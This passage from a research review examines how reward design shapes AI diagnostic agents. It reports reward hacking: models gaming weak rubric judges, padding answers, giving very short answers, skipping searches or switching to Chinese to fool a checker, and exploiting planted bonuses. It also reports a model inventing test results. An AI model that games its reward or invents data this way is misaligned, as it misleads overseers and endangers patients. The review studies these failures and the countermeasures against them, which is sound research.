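Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the evidence matters but its quantity does not. The regression only partly supports this. The result for coverage is inconclusive (p = 0.077), so coverage may still have an effect. The link between decisive findings and correct diagnoses is also partly a product of the method, because GPT-5.1 gave the top score to findings that almost force the true diagnosis and then made its own diagnoses from them. Some cases may also contain a clearer clue than others, which would raise both the share of decisive findings and every agent's chance of success.

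SIFT did badly on pancreatitis, a common disease. After training, Qwen3-32B was right in 74% of cholecystitis cases, the highest share of any model compared, but in only 35% of pancreatitis cases, the lowest. The researchers suggest that the reward works less well when no single finding is decisive, as in pancreatitis, which doctors diagnose from any two of three signs: typical pain, raised enzymes and changes on a scan. But under their scoring instructions, a high enough enzyme level earns the top score by itself, so the agent had a decisive finding to look for.

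The way answers are marked may also explain the failure. If the record says "gallstone pancreatitis", an answer of "acute pancreatitis" counts as wrong, because the gallstones change the treatment. An agent that stops once the enzyme level confirms pancreatitis would get those cases wrong. The test set includes only 26 pancreatitis cases. Kimi-K2.5 reached 63% on them after the same kind of training, so SIFT does not generally cause this failure.

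Li and colleagues did not train any agent on accuracy alone, so their experiment does not test the claim behind the project, that rewarding only accuracy leads agents to gather information indiscriminately. It does show that a process reward can have that effect if it counts every finding equally.

### Does outcome reward lead to more tests or fewer?

Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison in *CDPR*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, on 23,377 cases from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied DiagAgent's training cases. One version received only an outcome reward, with no penalty for ordering tests. The other also received a process reward based on how each move compared with the alternatives.

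When the agent seems undecided, the software takes up to four moves that it considers likely and plays each one forward for up to three more steps, several times over. Each continuation receives a score:

U = correct − charge per test − charge for price − charge for unavailable tests.

The process reward for a move is its average U minus the average for all the candidate moves. This shows whether the agent chose well among its options, without needing a list of recommended tests. The total reward for an attempt is the outcome reward plus half the sum of its process rewards.

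| Training | Correct diagnoses | Tests per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 1.38 | $39.80 |
| Outcome reward only | 47.3% | 2.55 | $52.30 |
| With process reward | 53.1% | 2.10 | $36.65 |
| With process reward, no charge per test | 51.9% | 4.10 | $78.40 |
| With process reward, no charge for price | 52.1% | 2.20 | $79.20 |

Outcome reward nearly doubled the number of tests Qwen3-4B ordered but cut DiagAgent's turns almost in half, probably because Qwen3-4B ordered very few tests before training, whereas DiagAgent had just learned long work-ups by imitation. Training brought the two closer together, to about 2.6 tests for Qwen3-4B and about 3.5 for the 7-billion-parameter DiagAgent, whose 4.46 turns include the final diagnosis. Neither agent used all the tests it was allowed, even though the reward didn't penalize tests.

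Some of the additional tests under outcome reward were probably useful, since accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. Others were avoidable, because the agent with the process reward was more accurate with fewer and cheaper tests. But only the process reward subtracted charges for tests. Peng and colleagues have no run that subtracts the same charges from the outcome reward, so their results can't separate the benefit of comparing moves from the benefit of charging for tests.

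Without the penalty for each test, the agent ordered about twice as many tests and was slightly less accurate, the clearest example of over-testing in these studies. It also ordered more tests than the agent rewarded only for the outcome, so a process reward can make over-testing worse if it doesn't limit the number of tests. Removing only the penalty for price left the number of tests almost unchanged but more than doubled their total cost, which is a reason not to use the same penalty for every test.

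DiagAgent's largest version did poorly in the same setting. It ordered 6.16 tests per case at a cost of $192 and was right in 41.3% of cases. The unfamiliar simulator puts it at a disadvantage, but a reward that favors ordering any test with a modest chance of being on the list would likely lead to this many tests. On a private set of hospital cases, DiagAgent was more accurate than the new agent (34.2% against 30.1%) but spent 16 times as much.

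Three physicians also rated 300 individual decisions. They gave the agent trained with the process reward 4.7 out of 5 for how much its choices advanced the diagnosis, while the next best system got 4.0. This comparison left out the agent trained with only an outcome reward, so the ratings don't show that the process reward improved decisions.

There is also evidence that rewarding only the final diagnosis can lead an agent to stop investigating too soon. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that consults guidelines, records of similar patients and medical literature. With outcome reward alone, its investigations shrank to about three steps. With added rewards for finding relevant evidence and varying its searches, they grew to more than 5.5 steps, and accuracy was 13.7% higher. The outcome-only agent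 had therefore missed a policy that would have earned it a higher outcome score, as happened in Murphy and Saenz's diagnostic task. These steps are searches, which pose no risk to the patient, so the result doesn't show how many medical tests an agent should order.

Outcome reward can lengthen a work-up that starts too short and shorten one that starts too long, and it may stop at a poor compromise. These comparisons therefore don't support a general rule that it causes either over-testing or under-testing. Process rewards have a more predictable effect on which tests the agent orders, but they can encourage unnecessary tests unless they also penalize testing.

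The evidence on under-testing is harder to interpret. Rewarding DiagAgent's 7-billion-parameter model for ordering tests raised the share of reference tests it ordered from 34% to 47%, but raised its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Many of the added tests may have been unnecessary, or they may have protected patients in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many dangerous diseases the versions trained with and without this reward miss, and how much harm their tests cause.

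## How rubrics are gamed in turn

A rubric score is still a proxy, and an agent can game it by exploiting either the judge or the rubric. The judge may credit a criterion that the agent did not meet. In the appendicitis example from "What a process-level rubric is and why it is proposed", the agent might ask whether the pain gets worse when the patient moves, and a careless judge might accept that as asking whether the pain has moved. The rubric may also omit something that matters. The rubric in this example has no criterion against unnecessary scans, so an agent could add two to work-up A and still score 0.80 with a perfect judge.

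Researchers can find the judge's errors by having a better judge apply the same rubric. The better judge will still miss anything the rubric omits, so researchers have to compare the results without the rubric to find those omissions.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each run, a single judge supplied the reward for GRPO, either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge). A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. On medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on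 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
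| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These are shares of the new credits, not of the whole score. Some rise in them is expected once a model has learned most of what it can, because the judge's mistakes then make up more of the remaining gains. But the answers also got worse late in training. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in wrong credits under the weak judge, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

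A routine check against medical experts' marks would have given little warning. On a separate set of answers, the weak judge scored 76.3 and the strong judge 80.2 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so by this standard they were no better than the strong judge. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's own mistakes.

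### How judges give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit, had GPT-5.4 explain each one, and sorted the explanations into three kinds of error. The criteria below paraphrase items from their rubrics and from HealthBench, and the answers are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
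| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood | Gives the changes in volume but doesn't mention dilution |
| The judge infers something the answer doesn't state | 35% | Advises the reader to consult a doctor before doing anything | Mentions that doctors usually treat the condition with tablets |
| The judge accepts a loose match | 29% | Explains that venous dermatitis, a rash linked to poor circulation, shares features with other skin conditions | Describes venous dermatitis and names other skin conditions, without comparing them |

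The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share for both judges. These shares also barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same types, which the model can still exploit.

### Longer answers with more mistakes

The medical model trained with the strong judge shows the other fault. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show how the answers differed.

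| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a warning or a particular style, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of criteria met rose most for safety warnings, such as advice to see a doctor, from 26% to 60%.

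Mahmoud and colleagues also counted factual claims. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward including something tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The model probably made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

However, the judges without the rubric were not neutral. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They rated factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. No physicians compared the two sets of answers. The result is good evidence that the rubric omitted qualities these judges had been told to value, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off with the untrained model.

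After the same training, the overall rating on HealthBench prompts fell by only 0.24, while the HealthBench score rose by almost half. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content, so the smaller decline fits the explanation. The questions also differ, however, which could affect the result. A second rubric can therefore reveal a judge's mistakes but still miss problems that neither rubric covers.

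Some criteria reward specific wording. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a rubric from the same collection for a question about the usual age for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. The rubric gives credit for the exact phrase "ligament laxity", for a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and for using each of two names for the injury at least twice. Even a judge that applies these criteria perfectly will reward a worse answer to a simple question.

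### From written answers to work-ups

In these experiments, the model wrote one answer to a question that already contained all the information it would get. A diagnostic agent leaves a log of its actions, which makes some criteria much harder to game. Software can check the log, instead of the agent's prose, for whether the agent ordered a pregnancy test and whether it did so before the CT scan.

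Other criteria still depend on what the agent writes. If a rubric gives points for considering a blood clot in the lung, the agent can name the condition in its reasoning without asking any questions about it. The judge then has to decide whether a mention counts as consideration, and this is where judges make loose matches and generous inferences. A judge might also check only part of a criterion such as "orders a wound culture at the right time", confirming that the agent ordered the culture but not when.

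The problem of omissions probably carries over more fully. DiagBench's rubrics have no negative weights, so training on them would reward an agent for adding tests, much as the medical rubrics rewarded adding sentences. Unnecessary tests can do more harm than unnecessary text, since a biopsy can injure a patient. Turn limits and charges for tests would restrain this, but they also apply to useful tests. The size of the effect in a diagnostic agent is uncertain because the figures from Mahmoud and colleagues come only from written answers.

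### Credit for warmth at every turn

Doctor-R1 (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a diagnostic agent. It has 8 billion parameters and questions a simulated patient for up to ten turns. After each turn, a judge built on the same base model scores it from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, information gathering and empathy. The reward for a turn is normally the weighted average of these scores divided by 5.

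Empathy has a weight of 0.5 out of a total of 6.2, so full marks for it add about 0.08 to the reward for each turn, whatever the agent asks. Over ten turns that comes to about 0.81, compared with 1 for a correct final diagnosis. Repeating sympathetic sentences is an obvious shortcut, because they are much easier to produce than well-chosen questions and the formula doesn't reduce the credit for repetition.

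The results on MAQuE, a benchmark with simulated patients, show where the process reward had the most effect.

| Version | Accuracy | Coverage of relevant information | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.0 | 33.5 | 43.2 |
| Trained without the process reward | 52.0 | 36.1 | 63.2 |
| Full Doctor-R1 | 60.0 | 38.5 | 93.8 |

The process reward raised the empathy score by 31 points, accuracy by 8 and coverage by 2. The agent could have produced this pattern by gaming the empathy score or by learning a good bedside manner. Five annotators without medical training also ranked Doctor-R1 first for empathy in blind comparisons with four other models, which suggests that its empathy score reflects more than the judge's preferences. But we can't tell from the scores whether the agent was responding to each patient or repeating phrases that had scored well.

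Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this ambiguity by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, then trained Qwen3-4B on health questions. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored only 43.2 when trained with a bonus for phrases of blessing, losing nearly all the benefit of training, and 36.1 with a bonus for praising its own answer.

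In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus tested, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. It learned to exploit a bonus sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature. Rewarding empathy is therefore risky, because good consultations often contain warm phrases. The planted bonus was much larger than the credit for empathy in Doctor-R1, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much harm the smaller credit would do.

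### One shortcut after another

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search medical literature and answer patients' questions. A checker split each answer into claims and decided whether the retrieved text supported them. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the agent found a series of shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Evidence | Fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
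| Very short answers | Average length fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for missing answer tags or fewer than 50 characters | Length rose to 216 |
| No searches | 98% of attempts relied on the model's memory | Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% searched, but length fell to 141 |
| Answers in Chinese | The checker's prompt was designed for English | Instruction to answer in English | The switch to Chinese stopped |

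Short answers scored well because they contained fewer claims that the literature could contradict. A diagnostic agent with a similar reward might make as few claims as possible, or rely on what it already knows about a disease instead of testing the patient.

With all the fixes in place, the agent's answers scored 0.601 for similarity to the reference answers. Answers from a run with a small local classifier as the checker, which had not triggered these shortcuts, scored 0.600. Each setup had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

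Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal can train a better model than a strong one. They use "strong" to mean that the checker marked a high share of claims as supported (86%, compared with 54% for the classifier), not that it was more accurate, so their conclusion need not contradict the evidence for strong judges. Their strong checker, GPT-4o-mini, is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues use as their weak judge.

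### Better judges and earlier stopping

A stronger judge is the countermeasure with the clearest measured effect. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the overall rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Ratings still fell with the stronger judge, so it can't make up for an incomplete rubric. It also costs more to run.

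Stopping training early can also limit the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop. In the weak-judge runs, it kept rising long after the panel's score peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need another judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score. Because the signal uses the same rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

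### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tests a measure that needs fewer resources. At each training step, software removes a random share of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only at steps that keep that criterion. All attempts at the same prompt use the same subset of criteria, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores from different rubrics.

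GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored answers to questions from outside the training set. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table gives averages for steps 400 to 600.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Stronger judge's score, no dropout | Stronger judge's score, about half the criteria dropped |
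|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 50.4% | 57.4% |

In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% with dropout, so most of the undeserved credit remained. Dropout also barely changed the peak (31.5% with it, 31.2% without). Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a medical model that scored higher than the dropout run's later average, but finding that peak takes regular checks with a judge that costs about 20 times as much.

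The medical gain is also uncertain because most settings had only one training run. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The three-point gap between the two runs with identical setups is larger than the two-point gain in the 8-billion-parameter medical model. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

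Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several reward the same thing, because one of them usually remains. Dropping similar criteria together raised the 8-billion-parameter models' scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Dropping too many criteria does harm, and with 60% dropped, the medical score was slightly lower than with no dropout.

Which criteria the software drops matters more for diagnostic agents. The medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria each, while DiagBench has about eight per case, so removing half would leave a very rough measure of the work-up. If the software dropped the rule about ruling out pregnancy before a CT scan, the agent could break it at that step without losing reward. The researchers suggest, but don't test, always keeping criteria that must always apply.

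### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's omissions in place. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that looks for these omissions before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that the answer has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are kept. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

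For example, an answer might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. It would get full marks under a rubric that checks only the capital's name, so the repair is to add a check on the location. Similarly, an attack on the appendicitis rubric could show that it has no criterion for the diagnosis.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. Rubrics written directly by a language model identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% after repair. When the model described possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. The repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons of models trained with different rubrics.

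These were general tasks, and the attacker's job is harder in medicine because a bad work-up may look reasonable to a language model that doesn't know which omissions are dangerous. If the model that confirms defects is wrong, the repair can add a bad rule. Physicians could review the attacks, probably in less time than it would take them to write every rubric from scratch, but *Rubric Armor* doesn't test this.

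### Vetoes for dangerous errors

A weighted average can hide a dangerous mistake. In Doctor-R1's scoring, a turn with −1 for safety and +5 for each of the other seven qualities would average to a reward of 0.81. Lai and colleagues prevent this with a veto. Any negative safety score sets the reward for the turn to −1, and any negative score for reasoning or medical accuracy sets it to −0.75. If the appendicitis rubric used a veto, work-up B would lose all its points for ordering the CT scan before the pregnancy test, instead of keeping a score of 0.25.

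The evidence that vetoes help is indirect. On HealthBench's emergency cases, Doctor-R1 scored 54.4 with the process reward and 51.2 without it. The veto is only part of that reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the veto.

A veto works only if the judge recognizes the danger. It is better suited to harmful advice, which appears in a particular turn, than to a question the agent never asks. If a patient has chest pain, for example, each turn might look safe even though the agent never checks for a heart attack. Good turns can also outweigh a veto on a single turn if developers add up the rewards for a conversation. One dangerous turn at −1 and nine good ones at 0.8 still total 6.2. To prevent this, the veto would have to apply to the whole work-up.

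Strict vetoes can also teach an agent to avoid risky tests that are justified, if the judge sometimes mistakes those tests for dangerous ones.

### Process credit only for a correct diagnosis

Another option is to withhold process credit when the final answer is wrong, so that an agent can't score well on good-looking work-ups alone. SIFT's main setting does this, as described in "Rewarding useful steps during training". *MedAction*'s cap on test credit is milder.

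Ji and colleagues use multiplication instead:

reward = answer score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty.

The checker score runs from −1 to 1, so full support doubles the reward for an answer, and an answer score of zero earns nothing however well the literature supports the answer. But one-sixth of the answer score depended on length, with full marks from 80 characters. An answer of that length with no words in common with the reference answer would still score 0.17, and full support from the checker would raise this to 0.33. The agent also found its three shortcuts despite this form of reward. Making process credit conditional on the answer score stops it from compensating for a wrong answer only if the measure of correctness is sound. If the judge accepts a vague diagnosis, the agent receives the process credit as well.

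The main drawback of conditional credit is that it discards the information in failed attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at a difficult case end in the wrong diagnosis, but four include the decisive scan and four include no useful tests. GRPO would reinforce ordering the scan if process credit were unconditional, but with conditional credit all eight attempts score zero and provide no training signal. The loss is greatest for rare diseases and early in training, when correct diagnoses are scarce. SIFT partly restores the signal by giving credit for failed attempts on rare diseases, though it did this for only one model.

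Conditional credit also brings back two faults of an outcome reward. An agent that misreads one scan loses the credit for a good work-up, and an agent that makes a justified referral gets no credit unless the developers count the referral as a correct outcome.

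## When a good work-up score and a good diagnosis come apart

The countermeasures in the previous section protect a rubric against an agent that exploits it, but they don't help if the criteria are poor guides to diagnosis. An agent could then meet every criterion honestly, and a judge could grade it correctly, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. An agent could also reach the right diagnosis safely through steps that the criteria don't credit. Some evidence on this comes from AI systems, and much more comes from medicine's long experience of grading doctors.

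### A system built from the best parts

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi et al., 2025) compared process scores with diagnostic accuracy on 2,400 real hospital cases. Every patient had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis or diverticulitis. The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing prompts, used half of the rest to choose components, and tested complete systems on the other 1,190.

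They divided diagnosis into three jobs: ordering tests, interpreting laboratory results and ranking the possible diagnoses. For the first job, they listed the categories of physical examination, laboratory test and imaging that clinical guidelines recommend for each disease, and calculated

coverage = recommended categories from which the agent ordered something / all recommended categories

coverage-to-test ratio = coverage / average number of tests per patient.

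The ratio is meant to reward agents that follow the guidelines without ordering unnecessary tests. Interpretation was scored as the share of laboratory values that the agent correctly labelled high, normal or low, and diagnosis as the share of cases in which it ranked the correct disease first.

Each of eight language models first did all three jobs alone. GPT-4o had the highest coverage-to-test ratio (0.107), GPT-4.1 labelled laboratory values most accurately (85.4%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most correct diagnoses (78%). The researchers combined these three into a "Best of Breed" system, in which each model did the job at which it had outscored the others. They compared this system with the eight single models and 25 other three-part systems.

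| System | Orders tests | Interprets results | Gives the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Breed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |
| Most accurate three-part system | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Most accurate single model | Same model | Same model | Same model | 75.6% |

Best of Breed had a better coverage-to-test ratio than 20 of the other 25 three-part systems and interpreted results better than 19 of them, but it diagnosed more accurately than only two. Across all the systems, the ratio was not significantly correlated with diagnostic accuracy (correlation −0.057, p = 0.748).

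The error analysis points to two faults. In 7.1% of the test cases, GPT-4o stopped ordering tests before it had essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. Gemini was instructed only to diagnose, but when information was missing, it often tried to order tests itself and then made up the results. It invented results in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the most accurate system. In 174 cases, the most accurate system was right and Best of Breed was wrong. Of these, 81 involved invented results and 63 involved too little information.

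The first fault comes partly from the ratio itself. An agent that covers 60% of the recommended categories with five tests scores higher (0.12) than one that covers 90% with nine tests (0.10), even if the first agent left out the scan that would have settled the diagnosis. The researchers considered only models with coverage above 0.5, but that still allows large gaps in coverage. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that their process metrics measured whether agents followed guidelines but not whether the information was relevant to the diagnosis. The second fault arose in the hand-off between models, and none of the process metrics counted invented results.

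The correlation of −0.057 is weaker evidence about a single agent than it may seem. On the cases used for choosing components, the eight single models rank almost the same by the ratio as by accuracy (rank correlation about 0.92). Presumably a model that is better at diagnosis is usually better at choosing tests too. In most of the three-part systems, one model orders the tests and another gives the diagnosis, so a system that is good at one need not be good at the other. With only 34 systems, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3.

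The researchers selected existing models and didn't train any, so the experiment shows the danger of choosing parts by their separate scores, but not what happens when training raises a process score over thousands of attempts. Training could widen the gap if an agent learned to raise the ratio by ordering even fewer tests, or narrow it if the reward included the final diagnosis and the parts learned to work together. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may invent fewer results in the same situation, but the formula would still have the same flaw.

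### What a recorded work-up leaves out

Bedi and colleagues took their standard from guidelines, but most of the process rewards described earlier come from patient records or case reports. These show what the doctors did, but not which tests were necessary or which useful tests they failed to order. The hospital records behind DiagAgent's simulator contain an average of 29 examinations per patient, 26 of them laboratory tests. A diagnosis rarely requires that many, so Qiu and colleagues had a language model pick out the informative ones for the reference set. But the reference set still can't include a test that nobody ordered. If an agent orders a valuable test that the doctors overlooked, its F1 score falls just as it would for a useless test.

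A record also has no result for such a test. Qiu and colleagues say this is why they couldn't use real records for interactive evaluation, because there is no way to judge the agent's choice or what would have followed from it. A simulator can supply a plausible result, but it can't establish what the test would have shown in that patient.

*MedAction* shows how far case reports can differ from a clinician's judgement. On its 300 rare-disease cases, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of nine models, at 82%, but only 42% of the tests it ordered appeared in the case reports, the lowest share of any model. It ordered 60% of the reported tests, more than any other model, so its low share came from additional tests that the reports didn't include.

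A clinician also reviewed work-ups by three models on 100 of these cases without knowing which model produced each one. Two of the three were the same 8-billion-parameter model before and after the researchers trained it by imitation.

| Measure | Before training | o3-mini | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered tests that appeared in the case report (300 cases) | 45% | 54% | 51% |
| Ordered tests that the clinician considered appropriate (100 cases) | 39.9% | 48.3% | 66.5% |
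| Ordered tests that the clinician considered redundant (100 cases) | 49.1% | 35.8% | 18.4% |
| Correct diagnoses according to the clinician (100 cases) | 44% | 59% | 66% |

Measured against the case reports, o3-mini's tests were slightly better than the trained model's. But the clinician strongly preferred the trained model's tests, and rated the three models' tests in the same order as the models' diagnostic accuracy. This suggests that a work-up score can track diagnostic accuracy if it reflects judgement about the individual case. However, the comparison is small, and the same clinician marked the diagnoses, so a correct diagnosis may have made the tests before it look more sensible.

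### Competent doctors take different routes

A record contains one route to the diagnosis, and other competent doctors might have taken another. In *Degree of concurrency among experts in data collection and diagnostic hypothesis generation* (Nendaz, Gut and colleagues, 2004), six experienced internists worked up the same seven complaints with actors trained to play the patients. The doctors elicited an average of 114 pieces of information per case, but only 22 of these, about a fifth, were obtained by at least 80% of the doctors. They also considered an average of 30 possible diagnoses per case, with similar agreement on seven.

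The doctors agreed even less about what to investigate than the shared items suggest, because more than a third of those items were questions to clarify something the patient had said. An agent scored against any one of these doctors would therefore lose points for many choices that another experienced doctor would have made.

One remedy is to combine several doctors' work-ups. Nendaz and colleagues calculated that a checklist needs at least three doctors to reach a reliability of 0.80, on a scale where 1 means the choice of doctors makes no difference. Two people wrote the DiagBench rubric for each case, and both had read the same reference work-up before writing their criteria. Their agreement may partly reflect what the original doctors did.

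Having more people write a checklist doesn't settle which items matter. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors often disagree about what to include and how to weight it, especially for physical examinations, where training and tradition shape their opinions. It argues for basing the items on evidence about how well each clinical sign indicates disease. For a diagnostic agent, the equivalent would be to weight each test by how much its result changes the probabilities of the diseases under consideration.

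### Could an agent find better routes than doctors?

The best argument for outcome rewards is that they leave an agent free to try a sequence of tests that no doctor wrote down, so it might improve on current practice.

There is good evidence that an agent can diagnose well without copying recorded work-ups. All three of the base models behind DiagAgent were more accurate after training with a reward for the diagnosis alone than after imitating every recorded case, although they ordered fewer of the reference tests. Longer training would probably not have made imitation as accurate, because its performance levelled off after three passes through the data.

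*MedAction* reports a similar problem with training on ideal examples. The researchers had a language model reconstruct work-ups from published cases so that every test returned a useful result and the sequence led straight to the diagnosis. Training on these did no better than prompting the original model to reason in the same format. The trained model learned the format but got stuck when a test was unavailable or a case didn't follow the expected path. Work-ups that other models had produced by interacting with a simulated patient included inconclusive results and changes of direction, and training on them worked better. Adding several continuations from the same point in a case improved the results further.

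None of this shows that an agent found a better route than doctors use. Qiu and colleagues say they could not demonstrate one because their training scale and human evaluation were limited. Such a route would also be hard to detect in their data, because the hospital's recorded diagnosis counts as the correct answer. An agent that notices a disease the doctors missed is therefore marked wrong, and a better route could appear only as a cheaper, faster or safer way to reach the same diagnosis.

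The closest result is that the budgeted version of MAI-DxO outperformed physicians on SDBench. But its designers wrote the strategy into prompts, so the system didn't learn it from an outcome reward. To test properly whether an agent can learn such a strategy from an outcome reward, researchers would need diagnoses confirmed by surgery, pathology or follow-up, and physicians to check whether an agent's unfamiliar work-up was safe.

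Guidance also does not have to restrict the agent as much as the argument implies. A criterion that names a particular scan rules out alternatives, but a criterion can instead require the agent to exclude a dangerous disease and leave the method open. Peng and colleagues' process reward has no list of approved tests, but it still depends on how the final diagnosis is marked, so it would also penalize an agent that was right when the record was wrong.

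### Points for thoroughness in doctors' examinations

Exams for doctors used something close to a process-level rubric decades ago. In a patient management problem, a candidate reads about a patient on paper and chooses tests and treatments from a list. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem* (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) describes how the American Board of Internal Medicine scored these problems in an exam that 7,000 to 8,000 doctors took each year. A committee assigned every option to one of six categories.

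| Category | Typical points |
|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 |

This scheme penalizes dangerous choices, which DiagBench's rubrics don't, but it still favors thoroughness. Two optional tests earn as much as one essential test. A candidate unsure whether a harmless test is useful or unnecessary gains on average by choosing it if the chance that it is useful exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A doctor who orders only the decisive test scores lower than one who also orders several optional ones.

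Norcini and colleagues didn't test whether this penalized efficient doctors. They tested whether patient management problems measured a skill that multiple-choice questions missed, which was the main reason for using these problems. Over three years of examinations, they mostly did not. After correction for measurement error, the two kinds of score correlated at 0.86 to 0.93. Patient management problems were also less reliable, at 0.63 to 0.70 for four hours of testing, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for multiple-choice questions. Adding several hours of patient management problems did not make the whole examination more reliable.

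Patient management problems separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as most of the multiple-choice formats did. But together, the problems and the multiple-choice questions explained only 12% to 15% of the variation in the ratings that training programme directors gave candidates, and the problems alone accounted for 3% to 13% of that explained variation. Norcini and colleagues caution that the ratings may have been too crude to detect a distinct skill.

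Changing the scoring formula did little to help. *Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* compared nine scoring systems on 16 problems with 4,590 candidates. The systems included separate scores for efficiency, data gathering and therapy, yet all of them correlated highly with one another and with the multiple-choice scores. Asking for a diagnosis seems to have helped more. In *A Criterion-Referenced Approach to Measuring Medical Problem Solving* (1985), which covered 15 problems and 175 medical students, a score that included an open-ended list of possible diagnoses was better than the traditional score at separating students who had mastered the material from the others. This supports scoring the work-up and the diagnosis together.

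### Experienced doctors and checklists

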